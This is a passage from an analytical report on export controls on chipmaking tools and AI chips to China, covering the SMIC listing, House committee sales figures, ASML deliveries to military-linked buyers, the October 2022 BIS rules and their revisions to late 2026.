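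## Chinese buyers with military ties: SMIC in 2020 and the sales reported in 2025

The proposals of 2020 and 2021 rested mostly on what advanced chips could do for an army. Outsiders have trouble establishing whether particular Chinese fabs were actually supplying one, because company registers, customs data and officials' statements can link a fab to a defence group but seldom show that its chips were used in weapons.

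### The case against SMIC

In August 2020 SOS International, a defence contractor in Virginia, published a report on SMIC. *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation's Ties to China's Defense Sector*, a summary from the contractor's research arm, CIRA, reports that its analysts found various ties, including an ongoing relationship with the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned developer of military electronics.

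That is far from proof that SMIC's chips end up in missiles, since a group like CETC also has civilian business. SMIC's work for chip designers is stronger evidence of military use. It has made graphics processors for the Chinese company Jingjia Micro at 65 nm and 28 nm, and some of them went into military drones, radar and satellites. SMIC has also given researchers at military universities its process design kits, the files engineers need to design chips for a particular fab. Some of that research concerned radiation-hardened chips, whose main users are armed forces and space programmes.

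By early September the Pentagon was discussing with other agencies whether to add SMIC to the Entity List, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. considers cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer* (2020). SMIC's immediate reply, *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation Responses to Media on the U.S. Government's Consideration* (2020), described the company as an international foundry that strictly obeyed the law wherever it did business. The Associated Press (2020) reported that SMIC also denied any links to the military.

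SMIC managers have said that the company has no customers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). That could be true even if the army uses SMIC's chips, since a foundry sells to chip designers. SMIC's denial of any link to the military is harder to reconcile with the Jingjia processors.

Later that month the Commerce Department wrote to American suppliers that equipment sold to SMIC posed an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to "military end use". The suppliers would need permission to sell it, according to press reports cited in Taylor's *China chip giant SMIC shares sink on US export controls* (2020). Design & Reuse reported that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA deferred shipments, and that SMIC lowered its capital spending plan from $6.7 billion to $5.9 billion. In November President Trump banned American investment in companies that the Pentagon labels "Communist Chinese military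 companies". The Pentagon soon gave SMIC that label, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

None of these steps required proof that a SMIC chip had reached a weapon. The threshold for the Entity List is low. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, BIS may list a company it reasonably believes poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy.

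### The 10-nanometre rule

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, as Layton had urged. The same batch of 77 names included the drone maker DJI and more than twenty shipbuilding research institutes. The Commerce Department cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion and evidence that SMIC had dealt with "entities of concern" in the arms industry. In its public statement, the department did not name any of SMIC's clients or any weapon. In a call with reporters, a Commerce official claimed "hard evidence" that SMIC's clients were using its chips to support the Chinese military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official added that months of talks with SMIC had produced no solution. China's foreign ministry called the measure "oppression of foreign companies".

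Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China* quotes the BIS rule on licence applications for SMIC. The rule set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. BIS would decide on all other items case by case.

The stated reason for the listing involved less advanced chips than the rule that came with it targeted. In 2020 SMIC's best process was 14 nm, so any chips its clients had passed to the military came from that node or older ones. The presumption of denial covered equipment for chips that SMIC could not yet make. Officials acknowledged this when they called the restriction preemptive and described 10 nm as a "forward-looking technology redline". Suppliers could still get a licence for equipment to make the kinds of chips behind the "hard evidence".

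The words "uniquely required" narrowed the rule further. An EUV machine meets that description, but an immersion machine can be used to make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, so an exporter could argue that it was not uniquely required for 7 nm.

An October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), set up to study competition with the CCP, gives figures on how BIS applied the policy. The committee obtained data from two unnamed toolmakers on licence applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates.

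| Outcome | One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 57% of the 262 applications and denied 10%, an approval rate of 85% among those it either approved or denied. The data did not list the items, but the committee thought it very likely that none were tools for making advanced chips. If so, BIS followed its own policy, and American companies kept equipping SMIC to make the older chips that the military was allegedly already using.

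### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies and their technology into weapons production. State arms makers were slow to develop weapons, many of which were technologically backward, while the best electronics engineers worked in civilian firms. Beijing began opening its closed defence industry to outside firms in 2001, and in 2007 it set rules for how private companies could qualify as weapons suppliers. In 2017 Xi Jinping created a commission, which he led, to coordinate the effort.

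Because of the policy, Washington regards any capable Chinese fab as a potential military supplier. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said that SMIC "perfectly illustrates the risks". The concern is reasonable, since Beijing has the power to direct companies and a programme for doing so. But the argument applies equally to every good chipmaker in China, so it cannot help an export official distinguish between buyers. Anyone who fully accepts it should prefer a countrywide rule to a list of dangerous companies.

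Not all Chinese companies do military work. A private firm that wants to make weapons or their components needs a quality certificate, a security clearance and a permit. Several chip designers have qualified, including the processor maker Jingjia. These approvals are better evidence of a company's military role than the general doctrine is. The United States also uses civilian chips in weapons, and its armed forces have deliberately bought more commercial chips since 1994.

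The PLA has avoided some foreign processors for fear of hidden back doors, and people in the industry have said it would be least likely to trust wholly Taiwanese-owned fabs with its most sensitive chips. It would presumably trust American-owned fabs even less. This distrust gives some support to Lewis's proposal to keep supplying foreign-owned plants in China while refusing Chinese-owned ones.

### The House committee's sales figures

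During its 11-month investigation, the House committee asked Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron for their sales figures for Chinese customers in the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. These are the five largest toolmakers, and together they hold an estimated 80–85% of the market. Committee staff assumed that the figures were accurate, added public information about the buyers, and gave each company a chance to respond to the findings. The staff did not look into illegal conduct and accused no toolmaker of breaking the law.

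The five companies earned $38 billion in China in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. Their revenue in China was 66% higher than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year. Over the same period ASML sent China a rapidly growing share of its lithography machines.

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
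| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

By value, China's share of ASML's sales in 2024 was only 36%, because customers elsewhere bought the expensive EUV machines. It was 33% in 2025, and ASML expected about 20% for 2026, according to a parliamentary question that the Dutch government answered.

State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or roughly $26 billion. The committee concluded that anyone who sells to China's chip industry will deal with "entities under the direct command of the CCP". A fab's state owner could order it to work for the army, but state ownership alone is not evidence that any owner has done so. Provincial or city governments can also have commercial reasons for owning a chip plant.

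The findings on "restricted" buyers come closer to the question of military use. The committee used this term for companies on any of three American lists, and for their known affiliates. Besides the Entity List, these were a Treasury list that limits investment and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Five such companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every toolmaker between 2022 and 2024:

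- SMIC's Beijing company
- the memory-chip maker YMTC
- SwaySure
- Pengxinxu
- SiEn

The committee called them leading companies "working for and with China's military". Its evidence for SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn is mostly about Huawei. The committee describes the three as part of a hidden network of fabs that serves Huawei, and notes that an investment arm of the Shenzhen city government owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu along with the toolmaker SiCarrier. To connect the three companies to a weapon, a reader must also accept a link from Huawei to the PLA and another from the PLA to the weapon. The case against YMTC rests partly on surveillance. BIS listed it in 2022 because it might pass American technology to Hikvision, whose cameras the Chinese state uses to watch Uyghurs and other minorities.

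The sales total depends heavily on whether it includes sales made before the buyer was put on a list. Four of the toolmakers got 45% of their Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 from companies that were on a list by February 2025. Many of those sales came before the listing, and Washington listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn only in December 2024. Sales in 2024 to buyers already listed at the time were $2.98 billion for ASML, $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $786 million for the three American companies together. The total was about $5 billion, or 13% of the five companies' Chinese revenue.

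The lists worked unevenly. Between 2022 and 2024, the American companies' sales to buyers already on a list fell by 56%, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. In most cases the two foreign firms did not need an American licence.

Chinese buyers also seem to have adapted. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while its sales to all the companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that new fabs were taking over from the listed ones. It also pointed to an affiliate of the memory-chip maker CXMT that was not on any list and bought from all five toolmakers. It concluded that controls should cover all of China, because Chinese companies can share machines and knowledge faster than Washington can add names to its lists.

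The figures are good evidence for this conclusion, but much weaker evidence for the committee's claim that toolmakers were selling "the forges of future weapons", because they show who bought the machines but not what the buyers made with them.

### Parts for a military laboratory

In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported on individual deliveries by ASML and identified five buyers from 2024 with links to China's defence industry. Its journalists relied partly on Chinese import and export data, according to Reuters' *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (2025).

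One was CETC's 24th Research Institute in Chongqing, which bought a component for a chipmaking machine. Techzine reported that the institute's brochures describe it as home to China's only national laboratory for military computer chips. Its military connection is direct rather than through shareholders. The institute made chips for a Long March rocket in 1989, and by 2002 it had two production lines approved to supply the PLA with analogue chips, which process signals such as radio waves.

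The second delivery, a DUV machine, reached the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy on 5 February 2024. The academy studies quantum sensing, a way of making extremely precise measurements that could help a navy detect submarines. Dutch military intelligence has warned of China's interest in the technology. Nieuwsuur could not establish which model the academy received or whether ASML had needed a licence for it. Military use is only a possibility, since the academy is a research institute and quantum sensors also have civilian uses.

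The other three buyers were the commercial chipmakers SiEn, GTA Semiconductor and SMBC, a SMIC company. GTA belongs to a state group that the Chinese government classes as military-industrial. Nieuwsuur could not determine which products the three companies' chips went into.

ASML avoided most of the programme's questions in the written answers that Nieuwsuur (2025) published. The company would not discuss customers. It described the goods on the journalists' list as older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence, and said that it supplies Chinese chipmakers only with old technology. It argued that a supplier cannot judge for itself whether a Chinese fab should face export controls, because national security is a matter for governments. When Nieuwsuur asked whether it mattered to ASML what its customers made and for whom, and whether the company felt responsible for deliveries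 that could strengthen China's armed forces, ASML replied only that the Dutch government decides what it may export.

This answer fits the part sent to Chongqing better than the delivery to Shenzhen, which the trade data describe as a complete lithography machine, not a generic part. Either the trade data are wrong about that shipment or ASML's description did not cover everything on the list.

The foreign ministry was more forthcoming in replies that Nieuwsuur (2025) also published. It called deliveries to the Chinese defence industry undesirable, partly because of China's military cooperation with Russia, but explained that they can be legal because exporters may in principle ship uncontrolled goods to anyone. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter who knows that an unlisted product is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo must report it. The EU's arms embargo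 on China, in place since 1989, does not meet the regulation's definition because it is only a political declaration. Dutch companies therefore have no duty to report military use in China unless they have indications of a connection with weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. The ministry said that many report it anyway.

So even if ASML had known that the institute in Chongqing would use its part to make radar chips, it would have had no duty to tell the government. This is probably the most important finding of Nieuwsuur's investigation for the policy debate, and it holds whatever the part was.

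Judith Huismans, a China specialist at RAND Europe, wanted governments to consider controls on parts. She argued that ASML could then still export to China while the government gained more control, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*. The ministry said it does not control every part because some are so widely available that a Dutch control would have no effect.

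In *ASML deserved better*, published in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, van der Lugt (2025), a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, sharply criticised the programme. She objected that the journalists relied on four anonymous experts to call the parts ASML had delivered "crucial", but never said which parts they were or which machines they were for. She argued that the government lacks the staff and expertise to vet every component of a lithography machine. She regarded the deliveries as ordinary business under binding contracts, and added that Chinese buyers could often find the same parts second-hand. She also wrote that quantum sensors use older kinds of chips made with old tools.

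Van der Lugt's complaint about the missing details is fair. Without knowing the part, nobody can say whether refusing it would have stopped a production line for a day or a year. But she also defended the sale itself as normal business, which is a separate matter. Her distinction between old and advanced technology offers little reassurance about a laboratory for military chips, which may need only the older kind.

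### Old chips in weapons

Many weapons use chips that rules on advanced tools would not affect. Around 2009 China's defence fabs were making chips at 250 to 500 nm on 150 mm wafers. In 2005 a company spun off from the 24th Research Institute had TSMC make a radio chip for satellite navigation at 350 nm. Designers of military electronics have reason to be cautious about the latest commercial chips, because radiation disrupts smaller transistors more easily. The House committee itself wrote that older chips can be more durable and cheaper, and will remain common in weapon systems.

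An army can also buy chips abroad. A 2018 market estimate put China's spending on imported chips for military use at 30 billion yuan a year. In December 2024, a member of the Dutch parliament asked whether stricter limits on ASML's machines would help. The government answered that nearly three years into the war in Ukraine, Russia's arms industry still depended heavily on imported Western parts. Controls on the finished parts and checks on resellers affect such purchases much more directly than limits on chipmaking machines do.

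Defenders of the tool controls reply that advanced chips matter most while a weapon is being developed. The Chinese company Phytium designed processors for a supercomputer that simulated the flight of the DF-17, a hypersonic missile. This is the use Khan and Flynn had in mind, and it shows that a country can need advanced chips to develop a missile that itself carries old ones. But TSMC made the processors in Taiwan, so a ban on selling machines to China would not have stopped their production. Such a ban matters once foreign foundries refuse the work, because the designer then has to find a Chinese fab that can do it.

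Their other main argument concerns artificial intelligence. The PLA plans for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which computers do much of the sensing, interpreting and deciding. The House committee cites a count of almost 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, most of them to suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. These purchases show that military-civil fusion is happening in practice. They are weaker evidence of demand for chips, since a contract for AI software may need only a few processors.

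The committee quotes an American government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million in the United States. A shortage on that scale is a serious problem for China's AI companies, but it might barely affect the PLA, which could take what it needs first. The controls would then hurt the military mainly through its suppliers, if companies with too few chips build worse AI systems and the PLA has to rely on them. That is plausible, but the effect on the military would be indirect and slow, while the commercial damage is immediate.

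Old tools may also have military value for countries with weaker chip industries. In March 2026, a month into the American and Israeli war with Iran, two senior American officials speaking anonymously told Holland and Alper (2026), in *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military*, that SMIC had begun sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military about a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC sent chipmaking tools to Iran's military, Trump administration officials say* reports that, according to the officials, the help "almost certainly" included training. One of them said the tools could serve any electronics that need chips. NDTV's *Iran Military Gets Chipmaking Tech From China's Top Supplier* reports that it was unclear whether the tools had played any role in the war. If the officials are right, SMIC's conduct went well beyond what Washington publicly alleged in 2020.

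To address the problem of old chips, the House committee recommended barring China from equipment for chips as coarse as 40 nm and from every tool that can process 300 mm wafers. Members of Congress partly took up this idea in a 2026 bill. Such a rule would cover the 28 nm process used for some of Jingjia's military processors. It would also cover a great deal of equipment for making car and appliance chips, which makes it harder to defend as a military measure. A defence fab that still uses 150 mm wafers could probably keep buying most of its tools.

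## The United States rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales of the tools for making the most advanced chips to every Chinese-owned fab, whoever its customers were. For these chips, it had accepted the argument that a list of dangerous companies will always be incomplete if Beijing can direct any capable fab to work for the army. The same rule cut China off from the most powerful AI chips.

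### From the buyer to the capability

American officials had previously tried to restrict chip sales to China by buyer. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. Gregory Allen recounts in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the university obtained the banned chips through shell companies and used them to build world-leading supercomputers. Allen interpreted the new rule to mean that Washington had decided it could keep American chips from China's army only by refusing them to everyone in China.

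The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a similar explanation in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Older controls on helping weapons programmes generally applied only when an American company or engineer knew about the weapons work. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses", so it required a licence even from people who could not find out how the chips would be used.

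Rasser and Wolf (2022) put the idea more bluntly in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, writing that China's ability to make advanced chips was itself a security risk, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department until 2017. On this view, nobody has to trace a chip from SMIC to a radar to show a risk, and no evidence about a Chinese fab's customers can rule one out.

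Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced the change of aim three weeks before the rule. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

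Under a sliding scale, the tools that China may buy improve as the rest of the world advances. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the limit can stay fixed while technology elsewhere improves. Allen reported that the administration meant to keep its limits on AI chips fixed so that the gap would widen every year.

### The official reasons

BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and quoted an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It said China was also using AI to speed up military decisions and to run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming. BIS gave the surveillance of Chinese citizens as another reason for the rules.

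These reasons support the limits on chips better than the limits on tools. The most specific example in the rule is a pair of supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, that BIS believed served nuclear weapons work. The National University of Defense Technology built them with American processors, so Chinese fabs were not involved. BIS also stated that China was making advanced chips for weapons, but gave no example. The case for restricting tools was mostly preventive, because China's own fabs would be the obvious substitute once it lost access to foreign chips.

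The emphasis on weapons of mass destruction also had a legal purpose. American law lets the government control what its citizens do abroad only in connection with certain concerns, including nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. To stop American engineers from helping Chinese fabs, BIS had to link advanced chips to one of these. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* observes that the rule's justifications serve mainly to show that BIS was acting within its powers. They are therefore an incomplete guide to what the administration wanted.

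### What the rule restricted

BIS added eleven kinds of chipmaking tool to the Commerce Control List and began requiring exporters to have a licence to send them anywhere in China. All eleven deposit thin films, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, and none is a lithography machine.

The films form the contacts and wires that carry current to and from the transistors. As these shrink, a gap in the metal can spoil the connection where it once made no difference. One entry therefore covers machines that can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt without leaving a gap, if the hole is less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide. Another covers machines that lay down the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches. BIS defined the tools by what they can physically do, which avoids the problems with node labels.

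A much broader provision required exporters to get a licence for any item under American export jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, if they knew it would help develop or make chips at a Chinese facility that produced any of the following:

| Type of chip | Use | Level at which the rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processing data | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less |
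| NAND | Long-term storage | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM | Working memory | 18 nm half-pitch or less |

Most of these levels refer to something an engineer can count or measure. Half-pitch is half the distance from one repeated feature to the next. A non-planar transistor rises above the silicon surface, usually as an upright fin, while a planar one lies flat. "16/14 nm" is only a label, but a chipmaker can't easily escape the rule by renaming a process, because the rule also covers non-planar transistors, which chips at that node and beyond normally use.

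An exporter that did not know what a fab made needed a licence to supply it with chipmaking tools, materials, software or technical know-how. BIS would presume denial in most cases, and none of the usual licence exceptions applied.

For example, SMIC's fabs for 14 nm chips lost access to all American equipment, while its 28 nm fabs could still buy any tool outside the list of eleven, as CSIS explains. BIS therefore had to police what each fab did with its machines. Moving a tool between Chinese fabs could also require a licence, but BIS could enforce this only if it learned of the move.

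From 12 October, "US persons" needed a licence to ship, service or help deliver equipment, even if foreign-made, for fabs above the thresholds. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, companies and anyone living in the United States. An American employee of ASML could not repair a Dutch machine in SMIC's 14 nm fab without a licence, though a Dutch colleague still could.

ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura soon took their American staff off such work, Rasser and Wolf reported. Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the leading toolmakers stopped servicing equipment at Chinese fabs, where many machines need maintenance every couple of days. This only partly tested Khan and Flynn's assumption that Chinese machines would fail without foreign repairs, because Japanese and Dutch engineers without US citizenship or permanent residency could still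 help.

BIS also restricted parts for China's own toolmakers, including parts for older kinds of equipment. Exporters needed a licence for anything that would help develop or produce a long list of chipmaking equipment in China. The list includes lithography machines that can print features finer than 2,500 nm. ASML's early mercury-lamp machines could already print features of about 1,000 nm.

The rules were more lenient towards foreign companies with fabs in China. If a fab's owner was headquartered in the United States or another trusted country, BIS would decide case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the company's plans for complying with the rules. Soon afterwards, it gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their advanced plants in China. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said there would probably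 be a limit on how far these plants could advance.

This resembles Lewis's proposal to refuse tools to Chinese companies but supply foreign-owned plants. It also fits the security argument fairly well, since Beijing has less power over what Samsung makes than over what SMIC makes. Another reason was that Washington wanted South Korea's support.

### American tools around Dutch machines

BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 listed organisations but, as Sheehan noted, not to the chipmaking tools on its new list. ASML could therefore still ship immersion machines from the Netherlands to Chinese fabs, unless American law restricted them in some other way.

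A fab needs more than lithography, however. American companies dominate the supply of equipment for several other steps, such as deposition, etching and inspection, and CSIS says this equipment is essential to nearly every chip factory in China. A fab can't produce chips if it lacks the equipment for even one step, so the country that supplies that equipment has leverage over the whole production line, including the Dutch lithography machines.

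China's lack of EUV machines probably increased this leverage, because fabs that use multi-patterning instead need more deposition and etching equipment, where American firms are strongest.

The leverage would last only as long as no one else offered the same tools. BIS had chosen its eleven types because they had no foreign substitute at the time. CSIS thought that China would need decades to replace the lost American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Rasser and Wolf expected less delay, writing that Tokyo Electron and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, could produce substitutes within months. The United States could act alone at first, but it needed allies to keep the controls effective, so it spent the following months seeking matching rules from the Netherlands and Japan.

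According to CSIS, BIS did not wait for America's allies because Chinese fabs were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of new controls, and because the administration wanted to show the Dutch and Japanese that American companies would lose sales first. Moving first answered Layton's 2020 complaint that Washington asked its allies for sacrifices while its own toolmakers kept selling.

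### How the rule differed from the Brookings design

| | Khan and Flynn, 2020 | BIS, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Tools first, chips later | Both at once |
| Chips for civilian buyers | Keep selling, but screen for military users | Refuse the most powerful AI chips to everyone in China |
| Line for logic chips | 45 nm | 16/14 nm |
| Priority among tools | Lithography | Deposition tools, plus anything for an advanced fab |
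| Governments | United States, Netherlands and Japan together | United States alone at first |

BIS set its threshold close to one that Khan had come to prefer by 2021, but it departed from the plan on chip sales.

The restriction covered only chips that were both very fast and very good at exchanging data with other chips, a combination that matters in the large clusters used to train AI. For speed, BIS multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers just reaches it:

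300 × 16 = 4,800

To be restricted, a chip also had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Phone processors and most other chips stayed on sale, so the rules affected ordinary Chinese buyers much less than the word "ban" suggests. The data-rate threshold was easy to design around. By November Nvidia was offering the A800, which computed about as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly.

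Khan and Flynn had warned against restricting chips too early, and Allen accepted similar reasoning. In September 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without licences. Critics objected that this would hand the market to Chinese designers, and Allen thought they would have been right if the policy had ended there. But the October rule also kept those designers from having such chips made in foreign fabs, and made it harder for Chinese fabs to make them instead.

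Whether the rules work depends on how quickly the tool controls start to hurt Chinese chipmaking. Sheehan explained that chip designers, fabs and toolmakers improve by working together, but the best Chinese designers had preferred TSMC to Chinese fabs, which in turn preferred foreign tools. Buying abroad had therefore kept China dependent. A ban pushes Chinese designers, fabs and toolmakers to work with each other. BIS was betting that losing foreign parts and expertise would hurt them more than the new partnerships would help.

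Sheehan expected devastating effects for one to three years, after which China would probably find other suppliers, possibly including foreign companies that had removed American parts from their products. He noted that after Washington restricted satellite exports, the American share of the satellite export market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later. SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips when the rule appeared, which was early evidence against his short-term forecast.

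Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued that Washington should have kept China dependent and saved the threat of a cut-off until it was needed, because the threat's value was growing exponentially. Rasser and Wolf had anticipated this argument a month earlier, writing that it was too hard to predict how long the leverage would last. The computing power used to train the largest AI models was doubling about every ten months, but researchers were also looking for methods that needed less of it, and Chinese companies could rent computers abroad.

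Rasser and Wolf were more convincing about forecasting. Their point is weaker as a defence of banning everything at once, because uncertainty about future leverage is also a reason to keep some in reserve. The military supercomputers built with smuggled Xeons are a stronger argument against the alternative of selling to civilians while refusing the army. If shell companies can obtain banned processors for years, that policy is harder to carry out than Khan and Flynn had hoped.

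### Security or containment

The Biden administration had been divided over how far to go. Noema's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* describes a dispute between security hawks and economic officials worried about inflation and the chip shortage. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had warned Congress in 2021 against policies that were "too broad". The October rule suggested that the hawks had won, though people soon disagreed about what they had gained.

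Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called the rule "our defensive strategy", according to CSIS's *Seismic Shift*. BIS described it as a limit on China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" high-end chips with military uses, in an announcement quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Allen supported this reading, arguing that Washington had limited targets and did not want to push China into recession, which it had tried to do to Russia that year.

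But Allen also described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". He thought that BIS was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm line and YMTC's most advanced memory plants out of business. He considered this compatible with a security purpose, because military-civil fusion had made it impossible to weaken the army's suppliers without hurting commercial companies.

Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, described the rules as a "form of economic containment" in a Foreign Policy article quoted by Geopolitical Economy Report, a site strongly hostile to the sanctions. An industry observer quoted in *Seismic Shift* spoke of "technology containment" meant to damage China's ability to catch up. Later official language was consistent with this view. In December 2023 Raimondo said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

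The administration answered such criticism with the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies and normal trade in the rest. Sullivan had already argued for being selective in a speech in September 2022. He suggested that 80% of success would depend on 20% of technologies, and put computing, biotechnology and clean energy in that group, which is broad for a "small yard".

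Some details support the administration. BIS left most of China's production of older chips unrestricted, although China was gaining market share there and a government interested only in holding back a competitor would have had good reason to target it. BIS also expected a modest increase in paperwork of about 1,700 licence applications a year, only 50 of them for the newly listed tools. That number is a poor measure of the damage, however, because companies seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

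Other details fit the critics' account better. The limit on parts for Chinese toolmakers covered equipment for very old chips, which is hard to explain by the special military value of advanced ones. The evidence on flash memory was also thin. BIS asserted that advanced memory had military uses and mentioned its greater storage capacity, but gave no example of a weapon that needed 128-layer memory. YMTC was a promising commercial competitor that Apple had considered as a supplier for iPhones sold in China.

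Even if BIS leaves the limits unchanged, they will also affect more civilian products as the restricted chips become common, and each product's link to weapons will be weaker. Intel had mass-produced 14 nm chips since 2014, so the limit for logic chips was already eight years behind the frontier when the rule appeared. The strongest argument that the rules amount to containment is therefore based on Sullivan's own goal of keeping the largest possible lead in a general-purpose technology. Pursuing that goal means holding back China's civilian industry as well, even if everyone involved is concerned with military uses.

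### What BIS had changed by late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the tool provisions in October 2023. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) kept the original justification, again citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. In December 2024, BIS added more tools and a foreign direct product rule for them.

At the end of 2025 BIS removed three fabs in China from its validated end-user programme, which lets approved companies receive certain dual-use goods without individual licences, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The fabs belonged to the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

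BIS also tried to cover unlisted affiliates of listed companies, a gap the House committee had found in the toolmakers' sales figures. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Within two months it suspended the change because of trade talks with China and moved the start to 10 November 2026. Postponing a security measure for trade talks gives some weight to the view that the controls also serve economic bargaining. In mid-2026 Miller & Chevalier expected the rule to take effect in November unless the talks or something else delayed it again.

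Enforcement became more expensive for toolmakers. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment. After BIS put a customer on the Entity List, the companies had moved assembly and testing to South Korea and treated the machines as foreign products. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, so the shipments were worth about $126 million.

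Washington relaxed its controls on some chips, however. From 15 January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for certain AI chips with case-by-case review under strict conditions, while the government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's review mentions no similar relaxation for chipmaking tools. American policy thus moved closer to Khan and Flynn's original plan, under which China could buy some advanced chips but not the machines to make them.

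Ten months later BIS tightened the chip controls again with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also gives fabs fewer ways to show that an advanced logic chip from a designer without American approval falls outside the AI chip controls.

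## The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 to 2025

In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict their own exports of chipmaking tools. None of the three governments published the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. Some officials told CSIS that the governments had reached an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, since they still had to work out some details.

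According to CSIS's sources, the two allies would stop sending China advanced lithography machines and would keep their companies from replacing the American tools that Washington had cut off in October 2022. The promise about replacements also protected American toolmakers. Dutch and Japanese firms had seen little profit in entering fields that American companies dominated, because a new product line could cost billions of dollars to develop. With the American companies shut out of China, sales there might have paid for that development, and the new machines could then have competed with American ones everywhere else.

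### The Dutch reasons

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced new controls to parliament on 8 March 2023 in the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She gave three aims for controls on chip technology:

- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
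- to prevent undesirable strategic dependence in the long term
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership

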